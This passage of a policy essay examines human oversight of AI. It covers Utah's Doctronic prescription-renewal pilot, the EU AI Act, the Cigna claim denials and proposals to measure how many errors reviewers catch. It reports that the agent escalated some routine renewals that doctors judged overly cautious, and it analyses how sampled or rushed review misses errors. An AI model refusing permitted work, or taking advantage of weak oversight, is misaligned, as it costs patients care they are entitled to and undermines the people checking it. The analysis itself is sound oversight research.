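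The argument for the service is that people go without medicine because renewing a prescription is a nuisance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites research linking about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But his figure includes people who can't afford their drugs, and a quicker renewal wouldn't help them, so the agent could prevent only part of that 30%.

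### Which 250, and which 10%

Published accounts of the three phases disagree. Medical Economics (2026) and a law firm's summary, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, say that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that they will check 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement contradicts both:

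| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250, across all drugs | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Checking 250 renewals in each of the drug list's nine or more classes would mean at least 2,250 checks before the agent could act without prior approval. Under the agreement, phase one instead covers an average of about 28 patients per class and between one and two per drug. Common drugs will have more and some may have none, so the agent could reach phase two without a doctor having checked how it handles a particular blood thinner.

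The agreement defines phase one by the number of patients, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Doctors will therefore check more than 250 decisions in phase one, though three renewals for one person test the agent on a narrower range of cases than one renewal for each of three people.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no pass marks. It also lets the director of the state's AI office change the plan in writing. Officials have said the agent must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins, without giving a figure. Setting a pass mark in advance would make it harder for the state to go ahead after a disappointing result or for opponents to block the next phase after a good one.

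### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah released results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, TechTarget reported. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, bringing the total accepted to 97% of the agent's recommended renewals.

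The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors thought it was right to do so in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---:|
| Agent recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Agent recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Agent recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
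| Agent escalated and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| Agent escalated and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Each of the 87 overly cautious escalations means an appointment that a doctor thought unnecessary. The state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be more convenient for patients, but in the later phases it would also remove doctors from cases the agent had flagged as doubtful.

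After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where doctors and the agent disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

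However, a doctor had authorised each of these renewals, so a clean record in phase one is evidence about the agent and the doctor working together. It is much weaker evidence of what the agent would do alone, because a doctor who stops a bad renewal also prevents the incident that would have revealed the agent's mistake.

### What agreement between doctors measures

Prescription renewals have no single correct answer. One careful doctor will renew a blood pressure drug on the patient's word, and another will ask for a kidney test first. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because it would be unfair to expect an agent to agree with a doctor more often than another doctor does.

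But the 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. The second doctor accepted about two thirds of the disputed renewals and shared the first doctor's doubts about the rest, which were 3% of all recommended renewals. If second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and objected to 9%, as the first doctors did, their objections would have included those 3% and another 6% that the first doctors had accepted. Both doctors would then have accepted only 85%.

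Neither figure is an accuracy rate. A doctor who asks for a lab result hasn't concluded that the renewal would do harm, so most of the objections may concern safe renewals. Some approved renewals may also have been unsafe, because doctors judged each one on the information the agent had gathered. The state's memorandum lists information that a full health record may contain but Surescripts may lack, including recent lab results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease and a recent pregnancy. If a patient doesn't mention the kidney disease and the agent doesn't uncover it, two doctors can approve the renewal and the error will count as agreement.

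The doctors were also reviewing a decision that the agent had already made. Doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients let about two thirds of the faulty drafts through, and a plausible recommendation to renew could make Utah's reviewers less careful in the same way. Those reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which needs high agreement to reach phase two. That doesn't mean they biased their answers, and the company also benefits when an employee prevents a scandal. But since the state plans to remove the doctors based on their own verdicts, it should want verdicts from people with no stake in the result.

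A better test would have outside doctors interview some of the same patients, with access to their full records, and decide on the renewal before seeing the agent's recommendation. The state could also add invented patients whose records contain a known danger, such as a new drug that interacts with the one being renewed. It could then measure how often the agent catches the danger and, separately, how often the doctors who check the agent do.

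### What 250 good results can prove

Suppose that doctors find no serious error in the first 250 cases. The agent may never make one, or it may make them rarely and have been lucky. The usual way to state the uncertainty is to find the error rate r at which a clean run of 250 would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives an r of about 1.2%, so the clean run rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but is compatible with anything lower. At 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would contain about 120 serious errors. The bound falls slowly as clean cases accumulate:

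| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 28 (the average for one drug class in phase one) | 10% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even the 1.2% bound is optimistic. If the agent recommends renewal in 72% of cases, only 180 of the 250 could contain a wrongful renewal, which raises the bound to about 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every serious error they see. If they recognise only a third, the rate of serious errors could be up to about 3.6% even if doctors found none in 250 cases.

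The agent also has to stay the same. If Doctronic tunes it to approve more requests, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the new version, especially for the kinds of request the old version would have escalated.

Phase two would improve the evidence considerably because doctors would still review every case, but they would do so only after the pharmacy had received the prescription. For most drugs on the list, the delay matters little if the review comes within a day or two, since a doctor can still phone the patient. It could matter a lot for a patient who is bleeding and has just received another month of blood thinners.

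Phase three is where errors could pass unseen. Suppose that a month's 1,000 renewals contain five serious errors and doctors review 100 at random. The chance that all five fall outside the sample is:

(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × (898 ÷ 998) × (897 ÷ 997) × (896 ÷ 996) ≈ 0.59

The doctors therefore have about a 41% chance of drawing at least one of the five. With a 5% sample, the minimum the agreement allows, the chance is about 23%. If doctors recognise only a third of the errors they review, a 10% sample has about a 16% chance of revealing one.

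The longer sampling continues, the more likely it is to include an error. If the same number of errors occurred every month, doctors would have a 96% chance of drawing at least one within six months, but by then 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

With the same number of reviews, doctors could see more of the errors if the state concentrated the reviews on the riskiest drugs. If all five errors involved blood thinners and the month had 100 blood thinner renewals, a doctor reviewing all 100 would see every error. The agreement requires only that a share of all renewals be reviewed. It also requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but a doctor has already seen those.

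Doctronic also plans to have a second AI system review every conversation. An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and it could detect when the agent skipped a question. But it would review the same conversation the agent had, so it couldn't detect an illness the patient never mentioned. Doctronic would have to measure what share of errors the system catches before relying on it for the 90% or more of renewals that no doctor reviews.

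### What the doctor costs

Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity checks and retrieving records. In the published results, neither the company nor the state gives the cost of the doctors' reviews. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review would cost $4, the full amount the patient pays.

If one in every 1,000 renewals contains a serious error and the doctor catches a third of these errors, that review pays for itself when a serious error costs more than $12,000. A hospital stay for internal bleeding can cost more than that. Serious errors should be much rarer with allergy tablets, so the break-even cost would be proportionally higher. On these assumptions, it makes sense to keep a doctor's approval for a few risky drugs and drop it for many others. Utah's phases instead reduce review for the whole list at once.

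Requiring a doctor to approve each renewal makes patients wait longer. According to the state's memorandum, new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas the agent could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. The state doesn't yet have robust evidence that the service improves anyone's health, because it scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases. It has anecdotal reports that patients like being able to use the service at night and in several languages.

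### The board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new interactions and judge whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

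The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. Their main reason for continuing the pilot was that a licensed doctor still reviewed every decision, so it was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

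Officials pointed to the doctor's check, which is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April. But it doesn't address the board's larger objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can do without that check. Officials could have answered this objection more directly by naming the results that would keep the agent out of phase two.

In its memorandum of 6 May, the state addressed a more specific criticism, that the agent renews drugs without seeing the patient's full health record. The state conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little attention. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking at each patient's recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount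 last dispensed, without involving a prescriber.

This is the strongest argument in the agent's favour. If tired doctors already approve renewals by reflex, an agent that asks every patient about side effects could be safer even if far from perfect. But nobody in the dispute has produced an error rate for ordinary renewals in Utah, so the comparison is a guess. The memorandum itself warns that a pharmacist who knows the customer has information the agent lacks.

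The state decided not to require access to patients' records. It cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the people who most need another way to renew their prescriptions. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

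Part of the reasoning for this choice is weak. The memorandum describes the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine lab monitoring, yet it proposes lab tests for patients taking three blood thinners and a common diuretic. It also relies on the phase one doctor to limit the risk of missing records. That justification will no longer apply when phase one ends, so the state should reconsider the question before starting the next phase.

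The criticism made the pilot safer. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the memorandum proposed dropping flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats that experts had left on the list when they removed several risky medicines before launch. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug. For the blood thinners, the memorandum proposed that the agent ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and escalate any "yes", and that patients see a doctor after about 90 days. Rules like these protect every patient who takes the drug, including those whose renewals are not in the sample a doctor reviews.

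The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue but shields the doctor whose name appears on the prescription from discipline by the licensing division for relying on the agent. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the health law scholar Michelle Mello as saying that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

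### The physicians' objections

National doctors' organisations sided with the board. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone can't show that the agent is safe to work on its own. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before doctors stop approving renewals.

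The college wants evaluators to look for clinically significant problems that the agent misses and for differences between groups of patients. This is the right approach because an agent could agree with doctors on 97% of renewals and still miss the few patients for whom renewal is dangerous.

Two of the college's other points are less convincing. It treats doctors' objections to some renewals as proof that doctors are still needed, but the state's figures don't show how many of those renewals would have caused harm. It also warns of automation bias, in which doctors trust the agent too much. If that is happening, keeping the doctor's approval from phase one would offer less protection than the college assumes. The concern is at least as strong a reason to test the doctors better as to keep them in the process.

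### Whose trust the staging won

The doctor's review mainly reassured the officials who ran the pilot, giving them a reason to start it and later to refuse to suspend it. The early figures also persuaded some outsiders. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the review "very reasonable" and gave the 97% figure, explaining that it counted agreement by at least one of two physicians.

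The staged plan didn't win over the licensing board, probably partly because the board's members learned of the program only after it launched and had no say in the standards the agent would have to meet. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, has since set up a joint working group with the board. The state has invited the board to review results and help assess about 40 new proposals.

Patients' opinions are harder to judge. Pavelle describes repeat use as "off the charts", but people who come back are the ones who were satisfied, and some have few other ways to get a renewal. Repeat use is also weak evidence of how patients would view phase three, because every renewal as of that report had involved a doctor. The agreement doesn't call for patient satisfaction surveys until phase three.

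The right to ask for a doctor may matter more to patients than a doctor's review they don't see. In the forecasting experiments, people relied more readily on an algorithm when they could influence its answer, and patients who can leave the process at any point have some control of that kind. The state could test this during phase one by telling a random half of new patients at the start that a doctor will check the agent's decision, and counting how many in each half then request a renewal.

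### More pilots before the first is finished

The programme was still in phase one seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare, whose report is the latest public account of its progress. The original 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether Doctronic received it.

If the first 250 patients took seven months, the next 1,000 would take 28 months at the same rate, longer than the original term and the extension combined. More patients may join as the service becomes known, and the state may have deliberately continued phase one past 250 patients. Even so, the pilot may end before it produces much evidence about an agent that renews prescriptions without prior approval.

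The state has begun an independent evaluation, which includes checking Doctronic's reported data. In October 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its healthcare pilots. This addresses the complaint that the company's own doctors supplied the evidence, if the evaluators look for missed dangers as well as recalculating the agreement rates.

Utah has also approved other companies, including Legion Health, which has a pilot to renew psychiatric drugs such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. Its system handles only stable patients who already take the drug, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, and it can't diagnose or change a dose. The October expansion goes further, with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for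 drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One will let AI examine patients with mild to moderate acne and prescribe treatment for a year, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that another covers physical therapy after childbirth.

Two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Their participation suggests that some medical institutions are willing to work within the programme, but not that they think an agent should act without a doctor.

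Proposals now go to a panel of clinicians and other experts. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, the panel reviews them for clinical appropriateness and helps set standards of evidence. This gives doctors an early say, which the licensing board didn't have with Doctronic. Several panel members work for Intermountain or the University of Utah, so the state will need to keep them from judging their own employers' proposals.

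Mello warned in June that approving one use of AI in healthcare tends to lead quickly to a much larger role than anyone first envisaged. The acne pilot came four months later. In a renewal, an earlier prescriber has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the agent only has to notice whether something has changed. An agent that examines a rash has to make the diagnosis itself, and even a perfect record on renewals would be little evidence of how often that diagnosis will be wrong.

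## Laws that require a human check

Utah had to waive its rules before an agent could handle prescription renewals, while other lawmakers are adding rules that require organisations to keep a person in the process. The broadest is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, some of the most specific rules concern health insurers that use software to refuse payment for care.

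### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

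The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the safeguards, tell the deployer which ones to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For systems that identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

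Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency it calls automation bias. This may not help much, since awareness didn't protect the students in Skitka's flight experiment from that bias.

The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26, is to assign the human check to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or limits how many cases one person may review in an hour.

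These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

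A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The exemption may not last long for AI agents, because developers change them often, but it gives a provider a reason to argue that each change is minor.

### Which office agents the Act reaches

Most agents doing routine office work seem to fall outside Article 14. Annex III doesn't list the shop's refund agent or a coding agent working on booking software. An agent that helps choose staff is more likely to be covered.

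Even for the listed uses, the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

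In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidance on these boundaries. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives examples from recruitment. Software that puts CVs into a standard format, finds duplicates or schedules interviews can be exempt, but software that filters, scores or ranks candidates is typically high-risk.

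An agent might do all of these things in one run. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat linked actions as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A provider couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a hiring agent into a sorter, a summariser and a scheduler that together influence who gets the job.

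The draft also says that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by adding a person. This closes a gap in older rules such as the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing and so gives organisations a reason to add somebody who clicks "approve". The AI Act instead requires a person to oversee high-risk systems.

General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify. If a provider advertises an agent for almost any kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would presume that the agent is intended for them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. On a strict reading, the high-risk rules could apply to an agent that most customers use to book meetings. However, the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice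 can settle what the Act means.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that laws like this rest on an untested assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them.

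His second objection is that the rule makes the algorithm look safe even if the overseer can't catch its errors, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool that it might otherwise have had to reject. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it. A useless check can therefore be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix or abandon the algorithm.

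Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The first objection is too broad if it means that people can never oversee AI well. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked well with AI, and that large randomised trial gave the hospitals the kind of evidence Green wants. An agency that only names an overseer has no comparable evidence. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his point that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A law that doesn't address workload leaves that problem unsolved.

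Gathering evidence and winning public approval take time, and in the meantime people remain subject to the old process, which may be slower and less accurate. An agency should have to compare the algorithm and its overseer with the staff who do the work now. Otherwise, a demanding review could block a tool that makes half as many mistakes as the staff do.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

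The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment, which involved real payments, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which represented doing a job. Each also received a €4.30 loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would work or repay well.

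The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy in the hiring task from about 91% to 85%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate data to test the models on.

1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 saw ratings from a fair model and 477 saw ratings from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

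The warning didn't make the generic model less influential than the fair one. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality.

But the professionals often went against the AI's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

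A law that warns people only about trusting AI too much could therefore make some decisions worse, because a warning that might help a banker resist a biased model could also encourage the same banker to overrule a fair one. The professionals sometimes overruled the fair model in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. Their preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

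The experiment doesn't report an important baseline, the outcome if the generic model had chosen alone. That model strongly favoured men and people followed it only loosely, so their involvement probably diluted its bias, but choosing at random would have done so too. The result shows that oversight failed to prevent discrimination, but not that it made discrimination worse than full automation would have.

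Adding up numbers is also very different from a real job, and a real recruiter can interview the candidates. However, follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest that a workplace could add its own pressures. These professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

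The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends training, rules for overruling the AI and continuous monitoring of results. Monitoring is the most important of these for discrimination, because a recruiter may have a good reason to choose the man from one pair of applicants, and the bias appears only when somebody counts hundreds of choices.

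### What a duty provides besides detection

Defenders of a legal duty can reply that its purpose is not only to catch errors but also to give someone in the organisation the authority to stop the system. A clerk who notices that an agent is rejecting every applicant from one town can stop it without first persuading a software supplier. That authority is useful even if the clerk misses most individual errors, because a complaint or a news report can reveal the problem instead.

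The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The data protection law lets people contest some automated decisions and have a person review them. Reviewing an appeal is a different task from approving routine cases one after another, because the person appealing can supply information that neither the system nor the first reviewer had, such as a missing medical report.

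Green's objection doesn't remove these benefits, but an organisation could provide all three without having a person approve every decision. It could do so by appointing a manager who can switch the system off, keeping good records and employing people to hear appeals.

Appeals also can't replace accurate first decisions, because they help few of the people who need them. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. That is roughly 98,000 appeals. If 5% of the denials were wrong, appeals could have corrected at most 4% of those roughly 2.45 million errors.

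### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on the PxDx system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

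Cigna's doctors could deny a claim without opening the patient's file. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." In two months of 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims under this system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, the longer reviews would raise the cost from $12,000 to $1.2 million.

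Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the system allowed it to approve correctly coded claims automatically. It has also said that it uses the system to check the codes for common, low-cost procedures after treatment, so nobody is refused care. But patients may still be billed for a test they have already had.

The speed doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. If the policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly without a doctor. A doctor's review helps only when the file contains a reason to make an exception or shows that the diagnosis code is wrong. A doctor who doesn't open the file can't see this evidence, so the catch rate for those errors must be close to zero.

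Cigna's case also shows why the law may need to require a human check. In the cost test for the refund shop, the shop paid for the check and also bore the loss from a missed error. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, and the patient bears the loss unless they appeal. Even a cheap and accurate reviewer might therefore cost the insurer more than they save.

Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025, the court dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue. A ruling at that stage decides whether the complaint describes something unlawful, not whether the company did it.

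### California's rule and Medicare's trial

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the human check must involve. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

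A doctor who signs a batch of unopened files would struggle to meet that standard. The law also doesn't stop a tool from helping to approve care quickly, so human effort is concentrated on the decisions most likely to hurt patients. This suits insurance, where wrongly refusing care is usually worse for the patient than wrongly approving it. It would suit prescription renewals less well, because the dangerous mistake there is often an approval.

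The law still requires a procedure rather than a result. An insurer must periodically review how its AI tool performs, but no equivalent rule requires it to measure how often its clinicians notice the tool's mistakes. A clinician could glance at every file for ten seconds and agree with the tool. State law also doesn't govern health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many American workers.

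Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Before patients receive certain services, technology companies use AI to help decide whether those services qualify for payment, which is called prior authorisation. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but the software can help approve requests.

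The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves on care it would otherwise have paid for, which gives them an incentive to refuse care. The human-review rule has to counter that incentive. Lower spending wouldn't show that the rule works, because wrongful refusals also save money. To find out, Medicare would need independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

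### Who answers for a missed error

After Uber's test car killed a woman in Tempe, the car's operator faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, even though it had removed safeguards.

The operator was watching a television show, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. But many missed errors involve no such lapse. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. When nearly everyone misses an error, punishing the person on duty won't do much to prevent the next one. The employer decides how many cases a reviewer gets, what appears on the screen and whether anyone tests the arrangement. It should therefore normally answer for errors that a trained reviewer in the same conditions would probably miss.

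The AI Act broadly follows this approach. It fines organisations that break its rules on high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms. But a missed error isn't itself a breach. If the provider designed the system properly and the deployer appointed a trained overseer, both may have complied even though someone wrongly lost a job.

Separately, the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules cover injury and damage to property or data, but not a wrongly refused loan. In that case, the applicant has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or a contract.

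Utah's pilot showed that in the United States it can be unclear who would have to compensate a harmed patient. If the law required the deploying organisation to pay first and let it recover money from a supplier at fault, the patient would not have to work out whether the software or the reviewer failed.

### Requiring a measured catch rate

The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate their systems are. Lawmakers could require a similar figure for the people who oversee them. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argued that organisations should test human oversight and that nobody should rely on it where tests show it fails to prevent harm. Regulators may not need an amendment to ask for evidence that oversight works, because Article 14 already requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system.

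*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a trade-off between checklists and experiments. A checklist is cheap and can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. An experiment can show whether someone would, but it costs more and its result applies only to the task, system and workload tested.

For common office work, measuring how many errors reviewers catch needn't take much time. Suppose a company plants 100 known errors among a team's ordinary cases over a year, and the team catches 90. The team's true catch rate for errors of that kind is then probably between 83% and 94%. At two minutes per case, reviewing the cases with planted errors takes a little over three hours in total, plus the time to prepare the errors. If the company plants only 20 errors and the team catches 18, the plausible range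 is 70% to 97%, which is too wide to tell a good team from a mediocre one.

A company that tests its own reviewers with planted errors would have reason to make them easy to catch, so a regulator or an independent tester should supply them. The tester would have to keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, and the law would need to limit false alarms.

A minimum catch rate can favor the company that leaves more errors uncorrected, even when the rate is reported honestly. If one company's agent gets 5% of cases wrong and its reviewer corrects 80% of those, 1% of all cases remain wrong. If a second company's agent gets 0.5% wrong and its reviewer corrects only 20% of those, 0.4% remain wrong. A law requiring an 80% catch rate would accept the first company and reject the second, although the second company's customers suffer fewer than half as many errors.

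The law could avoid this by limiting the errors that remain after all checks. A company could meet that limit with a better agent, an automated reviewer, a person or some combination. It would have to publish a catch rate only if it relied on people to meet the limit. For hiring and lending, the regulator would also have to compare outcomes between groups, because discrimination often can't be identified in a single decision.

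Such a limit couldn't replace every human role. Even if a company refused only one valid claim in 1,000, the patient with that claim would still need somebody who could read the file and reverse the decision. Once a company had met the limit, a law could reasonably let it drop routine human approvals but still require a person to decide appeals.
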